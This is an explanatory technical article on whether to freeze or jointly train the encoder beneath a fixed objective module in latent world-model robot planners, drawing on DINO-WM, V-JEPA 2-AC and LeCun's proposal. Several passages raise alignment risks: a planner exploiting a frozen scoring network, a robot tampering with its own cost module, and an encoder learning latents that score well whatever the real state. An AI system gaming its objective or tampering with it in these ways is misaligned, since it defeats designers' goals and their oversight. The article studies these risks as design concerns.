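# Freezing or jointly training the encoder beneath an explicit objective module

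## The parts of an agent with a separate objective module

An AI agent that acts on camera images must turn them into numbers it can compute with and evaluate which outcomes are better. Many learned agents do both in a single network that maps images straight to actions, with no identifiable part that represents the goal. Other agents use one network, the encoder, to compress each observation into a vector, and a separate objective module to score these vectors. A planner can then search for actions with a good predicted score.

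The designer of such an agent has to decide whether to freeze the encoder or keep training it while other parts train on top of it. A frozen encoder keeps giving the objective module the same features, but the agent can use only what those features contain. Further training may make the features suit the task better, but it may also change how the same objective module scores the same scenes.

### The planning cycle

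Researchers often test these agents on Push-T, a simulated task in which a robot pushes a block across a table until the scene matches a goal image. The task is simple enough to illustrate every part of the agent.

The *encoder* turns the camera image into a vector called the *latent*. Latents vary greatly in size. The encoder in *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) turns an image 224 pixels wide into 192 numbers, while the one in *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (2026) produces 1,280 numbers for each of 256 image patches, or about 328,000 in all. The later parts of both agents never receive the image itself, so if the latent stays the same when the block turns by ten degrees, they can't detect the turn.

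A second network, the *predictor*, takes a latent and an action and computes the latent that should follow. Its output can serve as its next input, so it can predict several actions ahead without a new image. The encoder and predictor together form the *world model*. *What Drives Success in Physical Planning with Joint-Embedding Predictive World Models?* (Terver, Yang et al., 2025) uses the term in the same way.

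The *objective module* turns a latent into a score. On Push-T it is about as simple as it could be. The encoder converts the goal photograph into a latent of its own, the *goal embedding* $z_g$, and the cost of a plan is the squared distance between the goal embedding and the latent $\hat z_H$ that the predictor computes for the end of the plan, $H$ steps ahead:

$$C = \|\hat z_H - z_g\|^2$$

This only involves subtracting, squaring and adding, so it has no weights to train. Other agents instead use a hand-written cost or a reward head, a small network trained to output a reward for each latent.

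*When to Refine* (2026) describes the full planning cycle for Push-T. The encoder processes the current image and the goal image. The planner proposes candidate plans of 25 commands each, grouped in five chunks of five. The predictor computes the final latent for each plan, and the objective module scores it. The robot executes the plan with the best score, the camera takes a new image, and the cycle repeats. An episode allows 50 commands, so the robot can execute at most two plans.

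The designer chooses how much of a plan the agent carries out before replanning. *LeWorldModel* (2026) executes the entire sequence of planned actions, whereas the robot in *Learning Latent Goal Costs* executes one action and plans again. Frequent replanning takes more computation, but each time it replaces a predicted latent, with whatever errors it has accumulated, with one that the encoder computes from a new image of the scene.

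The planner usually searches for a low-cost plan with the cross-entropy method. As *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) describes it, the method samples a batch of action sequences from a Gaussian distribution and computes the cost of each with the predictor and the objective module. It keeps the few lowest-cost sequences and refits the mean and spread of the distribution to them. After several rounds, the distribution has usually narrowed around a low-cost plan, and the robot executes the distribution's mean.

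*The Objective Is the Bottleneck* runs this search in a simple navigation environment for 30 rounds, with 300 sequences per round, of which 30 survive, so a single plan takes 9,000 imagined futures. Since every part is differentiable, the search can also follow the gradient of the cost with respect to the actions. However, Zhou, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *DINO-WM*, got better results from the cross-entropy method, and Terver and colleagues recommend that method for both simulated navigation and real manipulation.

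*Supervise What Decides Success* (2026) makes an observation about this search that matters for everything below: the cross-entropy method ranks candidates by the cost alone, so nothing except latent distance decides which plan wins. Nowhere in the loop does anything check whether the block is actually nearer to its place. What the robot pursues is therefore the objective module applied to the encoder's output, and that composite is the *effective objective*. For an image $o$ and a goal photograph $o_g$, with $E$ for the encoder, it is

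$$J(o) = \|E(o) - E(o_g)\|^2$$

The distance formula is fixed, but $E$ appears in it twice. *Objective drift* is a change in how $J$ ranks the same situations when nobody intended to change the goal.

### Which loss changes which weights

Training changes a network's *weights*, the adjustable numbers inside it, while planning leaves them fixed. Training starts from a *loss*, a single number that measures error on a batch of examples. The training program works backwards from the loss through each operation that produced it to compute a *gradient*, which gives the direction and rate at which the loss would change if each weight were increased slightly. The program then moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. A weight that took no part in producing the loss gets no update from it.

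For a world model the main loss is prediction error. *Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models* (2026) writes out the version that *LeWorldModel* introduced, here slightly simplified, with $P$ for the predictor and $a_k$ for the action at step $k$:

$$L = \|P(E(o_k), a_k) - E(o_{k+1})\|^2 + \lambda R(E)$$

On Push-T, $o_k$ is the image before a push and $o_{k+1}$ is the image after it. The predictor computes a latent for the scene after the push, and the loss compares this prediction with the encoder's latent for $o_{k+1}$.

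Under *joint training*, the gradient of this loss reaches the weights of both networks. The error can then shrink because the predictor becomes more accurate or because the encoder changes so that there is less to predict. In the extreme case, the encoder gives nearly the same latent for every image, so the prediction error approaches zero but the latents are useless. This failure is called *collapse*, and the term $R(E)$, weighted by $\lambda$, penalises it.

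*Freezing* the encoder means keeping its weights fixed while other parts train. The prediction error has the same form as before, but its gradient now updates only the predictor and the small network that encodes actions. The encoder's outputs become fixed targets, so training cannot reduce the error by making them collapse.

An agent can have some encoders frozen and others not. In the agents that Terver and colleagues study, the visual encoder stays frozen, while an optional second encoder, for the robot's readings of its own body position, trains jointly with the predictor. When the planner uses both encoders, its cost is a weighted sum of the distances in their latent spaces, so the agent's effective objective depends partly on an encoder that was still learning while the predictor trained.

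A *stop-gradient* is a narrower device that keeps one loss from changing the weights behind a given point, while other losses may still change them. Zhou and colleagues' agent has an optional decoder that turns latents back into pictures, so that people can see what the predictor forecasts. The decoder's loss trains only the decoder, and the predictor learns from its own prediction error. When Zhou and colleagues let the decoder's loss reach the predictor as an experiment, planning got worse. Terver and colleagues block gradients within the predictor itself. When they train it to forecast several steps ahead, they discard the gradient from the earlier steps and send back only the error of the last prediction, which still updates the same weights but by a shorter path.

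A stop-gradient between a reward head and an encoder is easy to confuse with freezing the encoder, because it is sometimes described as protecting the encoder. It protects the encoder only from the reward loss, so if prediction error is still training the encoder, the latents that the reward head receives keep changing.

### LeCun's 2022 proposal

Much of this work descends from *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, a position paper that Yann LeCun posted on OpenReview in June 2022. It describes an agent made of separate, mostly trainable modules. The paper is a design sketch and reports no experiments on the agent as a whole, and LeCun himself calls it a vision and not a scholarly paper in the usual sense.

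The perception module estimates the state of the world from the sensors, as the encoder does above. LeCun's "world model" forecasts future states, so his term covers roughly the predictor alone. The actor proposes action sequences and improves them until their predicted cost is low, then sends the first action or first few actions to the motors. A short-term memory stores states and their costs, and a configurator sets up the other modules for the current task. The Push-T robot runs the same planning loop, except that its cost counts only the last predicted state, while LeCun generally adds up the cost over all of them.

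The cost module has two halves:

$$C(s) = \sum_i u_i\, IC_i(s) + \sum_j v_j\, TC_j(s)$$

The $IC_i$ make up the *intrinsic cost*, which measures how bad a state $s$ is right now, for example because of excessive force on a limb, dangerous heat, or an emptying battery. LeCun would also put social drives here, such as finding human company rewarding. The $TC_j$ make up the *critic*, which is trained to estimate future intrinsic cost. In his slides *A Path Towards Human-Level AI* (2022), LeCun equates it with the critic in reinforcement learning and also uses it to represent subgoals.

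LeCun requires the intrinsic cost to be immutable, meaning that neither learning nor outside modification can change it. He explains in one sentence that this is to prevent "behavioral collapse or an uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviors". ("Collapse" here means a failure of behaviour, not the failure of encoders described above.) The concern is presumably that if experience could alter the standard by which the agent judges outcomes, the agent could lower its cost by changing the standard, and nothing else in the design would correct this.

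The functions $IC_i$ are immutable, but the configurator sets their weights $u_i$ and may change them from task to task, so the balance between drives is adjustable. The way the input $s$ represents a situation can also change, because $s$ comes from perception or the world model, both of which learn.

An immutable cost can be learned rather than written by hand. In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Steve Byrnes collects the paper's passages on the intrinsic cost and complains that they include no explanation of how to build it. His own guess at a social drive is a network trained on human ratings of video frames (are the people nearby happy, is anyone in pain), with its weights then frozen by the designers. Byrnes expects such a module to fail even if it never changes, because a capable planner will search out odd situations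 that the frozen network happens to score well. Freezing the encoder would not solve this problem, which is separate from drift.

Nearly everything around the intrinsic cost learns:

- The critic trains on stored episodes. It takes a past state and adjusts its estimate towards the intrinsic cost that the agent recorded some time later.
- The world model learns by comparing its forecasts with what happened next.
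- The encoders are trainable too, as Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) spells out. LeCun adds that the gradient of the cost can pass back through the world model and perception, for learning as well as for planning.
- The actor can learn a fast policy that imitates the results of slow planning.

Meta AI's summary left open how to train the configurator. The proposal places a fixed cost on top of a perception module that learns, and the choice between freezing and joint training matters most in this arrangement.

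### Pretraining, training and use

"Frozen" and "jointly trained" describe an encoder during a particular phase, and the same encoder can be frozen in one phase and jointly trained in another. There are three phases. In *pretraining*, the encoder learns from a large body of data, often general images or video unrelated to the robot. In *training on the agent's own data*, the data are recordings of actions and the images before and after them. In *use*, the robot plans and acts.

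*UniJEPA* (2026) separates pretraining, further predictor training and planning into three steps of one algorithm. Pretraining updates the encoder and predictor together, on data that already include some recorded actions. The encoder is then frozen, and only the predictor continues training on recorded trajectories. Planning does not update either network. *LeWorldModel* skips the separate pretraining and trains both networks from scratch on the agent's data. *Toward Physically Grounded JEPA World Models for Goal-Conditioned Robotic Planning* (2026) compares its own variants with *LeWorldModel* and keeps the encoder and predictor fixed once the robot is deployed.

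| Design | Training on the agent's data | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen encoder | Predictor changes, encoder does not | Neither changes |
| Joint training, then fixed | Encoder and predictor change | Neither changes |
| Joint training that continues | Encoder and predictor change | Both change, in step with or between periods of acting |

Discussions of drift tend to conflate the last two designs. If the encoder is trained jointly and then frozen, the effective objective does not change. The same image and goal photograph receive the same score on the robot's first day and its last, even if that score is a poor guide to where the block is. The objective drifts only if training continues, or if somebody repeats it later and keeps the old objective module.

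An agent may keep learning while it acts or stay fixed after training. Zhou and colleagues describe an online setting in which the agent keeps collecting data to improve its world model. The improved model leads to better behaviour, which determines the next data it collects. LeCun's agent also keeps learning. It can correct its world model from the next observation while it acts, and it stores states and costs after every action to train the critic later. A fixed robot can go through the same cycle more slowly if its owner records a month of new pushes and resumes joint training before sending it back to work.

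## Why fixing the objective module does not fix the goal

LeCun wants the intrinsic cost to be immutable, but the cost module never receives the world itself, only a latent, and the encoder that produces the latent may still be learning. Write $C$ for the objective module and $E_t$ for the encoder after $t$ training steps. The effective objective is then

$$J_t(o) = C(E_t(o))$$

$J_t$ has a subscript because it can change during training even though $C$ is fixed. The same image $o$ can produce a different latent after further training, and $C$ then scores the new latent. A thermostat set to 20 can go wrong in the same way. If somebody replaces its Celsius thermometer with a Fahrenheit one, the setting and the switch are unchanged, but the heating stays off until the house cools to about −7 °C.

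There is a simple upper limit on how far a score can move. *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) derives it for the training of language models, where a "shaping" function computes a score from latents of the prompt and the response. These latents can come from a frozen model or from the model in training. Suppose the function is $L$-Lipschitz, meaning that its output moves by at most $L$ for every unit that its input moves. In the notation above,

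$$|J_t(o)-J_0(o)| \le L\,\|E_t(o)-E_0(o)\|$$

With a frozen encoder, the right-hand side is zero, so the score of a given input cannot change. In the paper's experiment, the variance of the shaping score was 43 times higher when the latents came from the model being trained.

The bound covers one score at a time, while a planner depends on how scores compare. If no latent has moved by more than $\delta$, each score has moved by at most $L\delta$, so two situations can swap ranks only if their original scores were within $2L\delta$ of each other. Near ties can therefore flip after very little drift. Latents can also move a long way without changing any ranking, and whether the rankings change depends on how the designer has stated the goal.

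### Byrnes's question about changing latents

In a post on LeCun's paper, Byrnes guessed that a social drive might be a frozen network that rates video frames. A commenter objected that LeCun's cost module reads latents from perception and the world model, not raw sensor data. Byrnes replied that this had occurred to him, but asked, "aren't the latent variables changing as we go, thanks to self-supervised learning?" (Self-supervised learning is training on unlabelled data, for example by predicting the next observation.) He was confused about how this could work, since the cost module was supposed to be immutable. The reply is attributed to Byrnes here because its writer defends the post's claims as his own.

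The same reply raises a problem with having people rate situations as good or bad and attaching those ratings to latents. A person in the scene may feel physically well but be distressed, so the right rating depends on whether the latent represents the physical feeling or the distress, and the raters can't easily tell. Even if they could, their ratings would fit the encoder as it was when they made them.

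Byrnes's original guess avoids the drift, though he doesn't say so. A frozen network that takes video frames as input computes its score without using the agent's encoder, so changes to the encoder can't alter that computation. If the network takes latents as input instead, its scores also depend on the encoder.

Another commenter in the discussion of Byrnes's post replied that immutability is a matter of degree. In the commenter's view, an "immutable" module still learns, but very slowly, when engineers replace it between versions. Engineers could also slow down the world model until everything around it, including people's understanding of it, can keep up. This would usefully give overseers time to notice a change, but small changes would still add up. A latent that turns by one degree a month will have turned 90 degrees after seven and a half years.

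A learned latent has no fixed units, so further training can change what its numbers represent. Its third number might mostly reflect the block's angle today and a mixture of angle and lighting after the next round of training. In slides for an April 2022 colloquium, LeCun (2022) describes perception as estimating the state of the world. If that means an estimate in fixed units, such as the block's position in centimetres, the problem would be much smaller. Further training would only make the estimate more accurate, and an immutable cost could still be computed from it. Some scores would still change, but because the agent had corrected a mistake about the scene.

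Ordinary training can make the objective drift even if the agent never interferes with its own goals. The cost module's weights would be unchanged, so inspecting them afterwards would not reveal the drift. *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, a post replying to Byrnes (H-JEPA is another name for LeCun's architecture), mentions a separate possibility, that a robot could tamper with its supposedly immutable cost module.

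### Four ways to state a goal

How much the encoder can affect the goal depends on what the designer keeps fixed.

| Way of stating the goal | What stays fixed | What the current encoder supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed scoring head | The rule or weights that turn a latent into a score | The latent of the situation |
| Stored goal embedding | The goal's latent, computed once, and the distance formula | The latent of the situation |
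| Goal image, re-encoded each time | The photograph and the distance formula | The latents of both the situation and the goal |
| Cost outside the latent space | A measurement and the rule that scores it | Nothing, when the agent scores its present situation |

Goal images are common in robotics. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* (2025) quotes the abstract of one well-known example, V-JEPA 2-AC, a world model trained on less than 62 hours of unlabelled robot video. Robot arms in two laboratories then picked up and placed objects by planning towards image goals, with no reward and no further training in those laboratories. The builder of such an agent can save either the goal photograph or its latent. This choice makes only a small difference to computation if the encoder is frozen, but it can change where the robot goes if the encoder keeps training.

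Byrnes suggests that an agent's "hunger" could be a cost outside the latent space, computed by a line of code that checks the battery's charge. Sensors could measure several of LeCun's other costs just as directly, but many goals have no sensor, such as keeping the people nearby happy or a room tidy.

Planning also makes the objective depend on the latent again. The battery gauge gives the current charge, but a planner needs the charge at the end of a plan the robot hasn't carried out yet. An agent that plans in latent space has to estimate that charge from a predicted latent with a small readout network, which can go out of date like any other head. But after carrying out the plan, the agent can compare the estimate with the real gauge and correct the readout, which it can't do with a fixed scoring head.

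### A rotated latent

Suppose a block sits on a table at position $(x, y)$, with $x$ measured from left to right and $y$ from near to far. At first the encoder outputs the latent $(x, y)$. After further training it outputs $(-y, x)$, which contains the same information but is rotated by ninety degrees.

Suppose the objective module is a fixed head that uses the first coordinate as a cost. Under the old encoder the cost is $x$, so the robot pushes the block to the left. Under the new encoder the cost is $-y$, so the same head makes the robot push the block towards the far side of the table. The head cannot detect the change because it still receives two numbers and uses the first.

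A stored goal embedding fails differently. The designer photographs the block at $(1, 0)$, and the agent stores the latent $(1, 0)$. Under the new encoder, a latent of $(1, 0)$ requires $-y = 1$ and $x = 0$, so the stored goal now corresponds to the state $(0, -1)$. If the block is where the designer wanted it, its new latent is $(0, 1)$, at a squared distance of 2 from the stored goal, so a robot that started with the task complete would push the block away.

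Re-encoding the photograph removes the error completely. The new encoder turns the goal image into $(0, 1)$, and since it has turned every other latent by the same angle, all distances are as they were. With $Q$ for the rotation,

$$\|Q E(o) - Q E(o_g)\|^2 = \|E(o) - E(o_g)\|^2$$

The latents have moved a long way, so the Lipschitz bound for a fixed head would allow a large change in score, but the effective objective has not changed for any image.

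This kind of change is plausible in practice, because prediction error does nothing to prevent it. If the encoder's output is rotated, the predictor can rotate its input back, predict as before, and rotate the result forward again. Every prediction and every target then has the same rotation applied, so the error between them is unchanged. Unless the term that penalises collapse favours particular axes, the training loss is the same for every orientation. The noise from using a different batch of examples at each training step may then be enough to move the encoder. *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping* cites 2023 work by Pashakhanloo and Koulakov in which this noise makes representations drift, with a typical displacement that grows as the square root of the number of steps. At that rate, four times as much training doubles the drift.

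### A rescaled latent

Re-encoding the goal image keeps the goal the same after a rotation of the latent space, because a rotation preserves distances. Most changes to an encoder alter distances, and re-encoding does not correct for that.

Let $x$ now be the block's distance from its place and $y$ a desk lamp's distance from its place. The goal photograph shows both in place, at $(0, 0)$. The planner compares two outcomes. In A $= (1, 0)$, the block is off by one unit and the lamp is in place. In B $= (0, 2)$, the block is in place and the lamp is off by two units.

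The old encoder gives the latent $(x, 0.1y)$, which represents the lamp only faintly. The squared distances to the goal are 1 for A and 0.04 for B, so the planner picks B and puts the block in place. The new encoder gives $(0.1x, y)$. The squared distances become 0.01 for A and 4 for B, so the planner picks A, which leaves the block out of place and the lamp where it was. The goal's latent is $(0, 0)$ under both encoders, so the result is the same whether the agent stored it or recomputed it.

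A little algebra shows which changes matter. If the encoder is linear, with $z = Ms$ for a state $s$ and a goal state $g$, the re-encoded objective is

$$J(s) = (s-g)^\top M^\top M\,(s-g)$$

The encoder affects the objective only through $M^\top M$, which rotating the encoder's output does not change. In the lamp example, the old encoder gives the block's squared offset a weight of 1 and the lamp's a weight of 0.01. The new encoder swaps these weights, so the lamp goes from counting a hundredth as much as the block to counting a hundred times as much.

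The robot attended to the block only because the old encoder happened to represent it on a larger scale than the lamp. The photograph shows both objects in place, and the distance formula treats all coordinates alike. If the designer tested the robot and was satisfied when it moved the block, the designer was partly approving a property of the encoder that nobody had written down. Training the encoder on a month of new recordings in which people kept moving the lamp might well change that property, since representing the lamp clearly would be more useful in training.

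A stored goal that isn't at the origin creates a second error. If the designer wants the block at $(1, 0)$, the goal is stored as the old encoder's latent for that state, $(1, 0)$. Under the new encoder, only the state $(10, 0)$ has that latent, so the robot would try to push the block to a point ten times as far from the origin.

Shrinking all latent coordinates by the same factor preserves the rankings given by a latent distance, because every cost falls in the same proportion. But latent distance is often only one term in a larger cost. LeCun's intrinsic cost is a weighted sum of several drives, and Terver and colleagues' agents can add a visual distance to a distance between body positions. Halving the latents behind one term reduces its squared distances to a quarter and leaves the other terms unchanged, so the balance between the terms shifts even if their weights stay fixed.

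Training on prediction error even encourages this shrinking, because smaller latents produce smaller errors. *Learning Macroscopic Dynamics without Reconstructing Microscopic States* (2026), a paper on predicting physical systems from a few learned variables, warns that minimising the prediction error directly changes the latent coordinates and can make their scale collapse. Penalties against collapse oppose the shrinking, but a penalty on the latents' overall size doesn't determine how that size is divided between the block and the lamp.

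### A lost distinction

In both examples, the latent still contains all the information, so an engineer who knew exactly how the encoder had changed could repair the damage. The engineer would switch the fixed head to the second coordinate after the rotation, and after the rescaling would multiply the first coordinate by 10 and the second by 0.1 before computing the distance.

Suppose instead that the new encoder outputs $(0, y)$ and no longer represents the block at all. A photograph with the block in place and one with the block on the floor now give the same latent whenever the lamp is in the same position. Then

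$$E(o_1) = E(o_2) \;\Rightarrow\; C(E(o_1)) = C(E(o_2))$$

for every possible $C$, whether somebody wrote it by hand, trained it on a million examples or retrained it yesterday. Training can cause such a loss without a full collapse, because an encoder can lower its prediction error by dropping a detail that is hard to predict.

A cost computed outside the latent space still partly works. A pressure sensor under the target spot would detect that the block is missing. But the planner compares futures by their latents, so it could not distinguish two plans that differ only in where the block ends up. The agent would register its failure every time and have no way to choose a better plan.

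Freezing prevents an encoder from losing a distinction later. It can't supply one that the encoder never had, and then the deficiency is permanent.

### What a stop-gradient leaves open

In these examples, a fixed head gives the wrong score after the encoder's output rotates, whether the rotation came from a reward loss, prediction error or chance. Blocking the gradient from the objective is therefore a much weaker protection than freezing the encoder, because other losses can still change the encoder.

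*Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation* (2026) describes an agent with such a block, MPAIL2, which infers its reward from demonstrations. Neither its reward loss nor its value loss (the error in its estimate of future reward) reaches the encoder. The loss for predicting latents does, so the encoder keeps changing while the reward head learns from its output. An earlier agent, TD-MPC2, trains its encoder on all three losses. When the researchers tried this in MPAIL2, the latents tended to collapse. The stop-gradient therefore helps prevent collapse, but it doesn't prevent rotation, rescaling or lost distinctions, all of which prediction alone can cause.

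*VIGOR* (2026) reports a similar effect from a loss unrelated to reward. Its agent uses one encoder for the predictor, the value networks, and the planner. A loss trains the predictor to behave consistently across altered copies of an image, such as copies with changed colours, and the paper warns that this loss can distort the shared encoder. To counter this, *VIGOR* pulls the latent of a strongly altered image towards that of a mildly altered one. This keeps the encoder consistent across versions of a scene, but not necessarily over time. If both latents rotate together, the distance between them stays at zero, but a fixed head reading either of them would still be wrong.

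In this literature, "frozen" can mean only temporarily frozen. *Learning Macroscopic Dynamics without Reconstructing Microscopic States* trains its encoder against a frozen copy of itself, which provides the targets for prediction. The copy stays frozen for only one pass through the data. The program then overwrites it with the newly trained encoder and spends the next pass refitting the prediction network in the new coordinates. This lets the prediction network adjust to the changed encoder in every cycle, which an immutable objective module attached to the same encoder could not do.

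So a head that keeps learning can be safer here than a frozen one, if it learns from something outside the latent. In the rotation example, a reward head that still received true rewards for moving the block left would gradually learn to read the second coordinate, but it would lag behind the encoder. *Decoupling Dynamics and Reward for Transfer Learning* (2018) warned early on that training can become unstable when the encoder and the "reward module" (in that paper, the part that learns from reward which actions to take) train together, partly because the encoder keeps changing the module's input. The paper instead trains the encoder first, freezes it, and then trains the module.

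The critic in LeCun's agent keeps learning, but it wouldn't correct the error. It learns to predict the intrinsic cost, which is computed from the same altered latents, so after a rotation it would learn to predict the wrong cost. The agent's memory would add to the problem, because it stores past states as latents, and the same numbers represent a different state after the rotation.

| | Can the objective's loss change the encoder? | Can other losses change it? | Can a fixed head's score for the same image change? | Does training on reward add missing features? |
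|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen encoder | No | No | No | No |
| Stop-gradient from the objective, encoder still training | No | Yes | Yes | No, though prediction may add them |
| Full joint training | Yes | Yes | Yes | It can |

Full joint training prevents none of the changes in the first three columns, but it can keep the encoder from omitting something the reward depends on, because the error in predicting reward pushes the encoder to represent it. This only works if the loss measures error against real rewards. LeCun's design lets the gradient of the cost itself pass back into perception for learning. If the encoder trained on that gradient without any other constraint, the easiest way to lower the cost would be to produce latents that score well regardless of where the block was. A stop-gradient prevents this, but the encoder can still drift for other reasons.

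## The case for freezing the encoder

Freezing the encoder prevents the rotation, the rescaling and the lost distinction, because the same image keeps producing the same latent. But the engineers who adopted the design did so to avoid collapse and to let robots use vision networks already trained on far more images than a robot could collect. The argument about stable goals comes mainly from writers on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their designers intend.

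### DINO-WM's borrowed encoder

DINO-WM, an agent built by Zhou and colleagues in 2024, established the frozen-encoder design. Its encoder is DINOv2, a general-purpose vision network pretrained on a very large collection of images. DINOv2 divides an image into patches and outputs one vector per patch. Its weights stay fixed while the rest of the agent trains and while the agent acts.

Zhou and colleagues want an encoder that doesn't depend on the task or environment and that captures where things are. They argue that training one from scratch in each new environment is inefficient and often impossible, since perception is a general skill that benefits from internet-scale data. DINOv2 was already good at detecting objects, outlining them and estimating depth, which is much of what a robot needs to push a block.

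That leaves the predictor to train. It takes the latents of the last few frames, together with the actions, and predicts all the patch vectors of the next frame at once. With $E$ for the frozen encoder, $P$ for the predictor, $g$ for a small trainable network that turns actions into vectors, and $H$ for the length of the history, the loss is

$$L(P,g)=\|P(E(o_{t-H:t}),\,g(a_{t-H:t}))-E(o_{t+1})\|^2$$

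The recordings contain images and actions but no rewards, and they need not come from an expert. The planning cost is the squared distance to the goal embedding, $\|\hat z_T-z_g\|^2$, as in the Push-T example. Neither formula is specific to a task, so one trained model can be used to plan for any goal someone can photograph in that environment. Zhou and colleagues contrast this with agents whose encoders learn partly by predicting reward, which ties the world model to the rewarded task.

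They tested the agent on 50 random pairs of start and goal in each of four simulated environments. It succeeded in 98% of the trials in a maze, 96% in a room divided by a wall, 92% with a robot arm and 90% on Push-T. These rates depended heavily on which encoder they froze. Success on Push-T fell to 44% with an older DINO network that summarises the whole image in one vector, and to 20% with a ResNet-18 pretrained on the ImageNet photo collection. In the maze, though, every encoder they tried reached at least 94%. They attribute the lower rates to the spatial detail that a single summary vector loses. The gap suggests that freezing a pretrained encoder is poor advice unless the encoder is chosen carefully.

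Not every failure comes from the encoder. The agent succeeded only 34% of the time when pushing objects whose shapes were not in its training data. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the predictor, which had trained on just four shapes and so could not easily infer how a new one would move.

A frozen encoder also makes the rest of the agent easier to study. Two predictors trained on the same latents have errors in the same units, so a researcher can compare them directly. If each had its own encoder, the one with the smaller latents would tend to have the smaller error, whether or not it predicted better. Terver and colleagues started from DINO-WM, varied one component at a time, and combined the best choices into an agent that outperforms both DINO-WM and V-JEPA 2-AC.

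### Why fixed targets rule out collapse

*Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models* (Hu, Dubost and colleagues, 2026) names two prominent ways to avoid collapse: inheriting pretrained features, and joint training with a penalty against collapse. A little algebra shows why inheriting the features works.

Write $z_k$ for the latent $E(o_k)$. Under squared error, the best possible predictor outputs the average of all the latents that follow a given latent and action in the data. What remains is the variance around that average:

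$$\min_P L=\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(z_{k+1}\mid z_k,a_k)\big]$$

A predictor that ignores its inputs and always outputs the average latent has a loss of $\mathrm{Var}(z_{k+1})$. If the encoder is frozen, the recordings determine both this loss and the lowest loss any predictor can reach. Suppose these are 4 and 1. Training can then reduce the loss from 4 to 1 only by improving the predictions, and it can't reduce the loss any further.

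If the encoder is also trained, it can reduce both numbers without improving the predictions. Halving every latent divides both numbers by four, so the best predictor's loss falls from 1 to 0.25. An encoder that maps every input to the same latent brings both numbers to zero.

This protection covers only the frozen part. Terver and colleagues also train a body-position encoder alongside the predictor, and because that encoder supplies prediction targets too, it could in principle shrink them.

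Someone still has to solve the collapse problem when training the encoder that will be frozen. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) solved it in *V-JEPA 2* with a stop-gradient and a second copy of the encoder, whose weights are a running average of the first's. The second copy supplies the targets, and the loss can't change it directly. Engineers who freeze the trained encoder don't have to solve the problem again, so they have one less thing to tune.

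### V-JEPA 2-AC on real robots

V-JEPA 2-AC applies the same design to real robot arms. Assran and colleagues first pretrain an encoder with about a billion parameters on more than a million hours of internet video with no record of actions. The encoder learns to predict the latents of hidden parts of each clip. They then freeze it and train a new predictor, with about 300 million parameters, on robot recordings.

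The recordings come from Droid, a dataset of people steering a Franka robot arm by remote control. Assran and colleagues used less than 62 hours of four-second clips, at four frames per second, from about 23,000 trajectories, some of them failures. The clips have no labels for reward, task or success. For each frame, the predictor receives roughly 360,000 numbers from the encoder and seven from the arm, which give the position and orientation of its hand and the state of the gripper. An action is the change in those seven numbers from one frame to the next.

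The loss has two terms:

$$L(P)=\frac{1}{15}\sum_{k=1}^{15}\|\hat z_{k+1}-z_{k+1}\|_1+\|\tilde z_3-z_3\|_1$$

The first term trains the predictor to output each next latent given the true earlier ones. In the second term, $\tilde z_3$ comes from running the predictor for two steps from the first frame, so the second step starts from the predictor's own first prediction. The agent uses the predictor this way in planning, and the term trains it to stay accurate when its input is slightly wrong. Both terms sum absolute differences, whereas DINO-WM uses squared differences.

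The planning cost for actions $a_{1:T}$, from latent $z_k$ and arm state $s_k$, is

$$\|P(a_{1:T};s_k,z_k)-z_g\|_1$$

The cross-entropy method minimises the objective, and the robot replans after every action. Assran and colleagues limit each action to about 13 centimetres of movement, because larger movements are unusual in the training data.

They ran the agent on Franka arms in two laboratories that do not appear in Droid, with a single uncalibrated camera and no further training. They compared it with Octo, a model that imitates recorded behaviour, fine-tuned on all of Droid. The rates below are averages across the two laboratories, with ten trials per task in each.

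| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up and place a box | 65% | 10% |

Twenty trials per task give only rough estimates of the success rates. The robots picked up and placed the box more often than they grasped it in the grasping task, which is odd because this gripper has to grasp a box before placing it.

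Assran and colleagues also adapted Cosmos, a world model that generates video, to the same planning loop in one of the laboratories. Cosmos took four minutes to choose each action and never placed the cup. V-JEPA 2-AC took 16 seconds per action, although it evaluated ten times as many candidates per round, and placed the cup in 80% of trials.

For harder tasks such as picking and placing, people supplied three goal images, showing the object in the gripper, then near its destination, then in place, and the agent switched between them on a fixed schedule. The researchers also tried several camera positions by hand until they found one that worked. The base of the arm is often out of view, so the predictor has to infer from the picture alone which way "forward" is. In one reaching test, the correct move was 0.1 units along one axis, but the cost was lowest at about 0.05. The robot still reached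 its target because it could replan after each short move.

None of these comparisons includes a version of the agent with a trainable encoder, so they can't show that freezing was the better choice. They do show that a frozen encoder can be enough for simple manipulation in an unfamiliar laboratory, which is a substantial result. Assran and colleagues acknowledge that the design has a drawback, because the information in such a world model's latents limits what it can do.

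### Stable goals, lasting audits and shared encoders

With a frozen encoder, scoring heads and stored goal embeddings go on working as they did when the designer tested them.

Freezing the encoder also keeps audits valid for longer. An auditor could have the objective module score ten thousand test scenes and check the ranking against people's judgements, and the result would still hold after another year of training the predictor. Tools that translate latents into something people can read stay valid too. In *CriticJEPA*, Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained a linear readout that recovers a simulated robot's position in a maze almost perfectly from the latents of a frozen world model. They used it to inspect the planner's intermediate goals and found that 14.3% lay within 0.8 metres of a wall in failed runs, against 7.1% in successful runs. If the encoder had gone on training, they would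 have had to refit the readout before they could trust it.

However, an audit of scenes does not show which plans the robot will choose. The planner scores predicted latents, and a retrained predictor may forecast a different latent for the same plan. The robot might then take a different route to the same goal, or fail to reach it, even though its ranking of outcomes has not changed. Anyone testing the robot's choice of plans has to repeat the test whenever the predictor changes.

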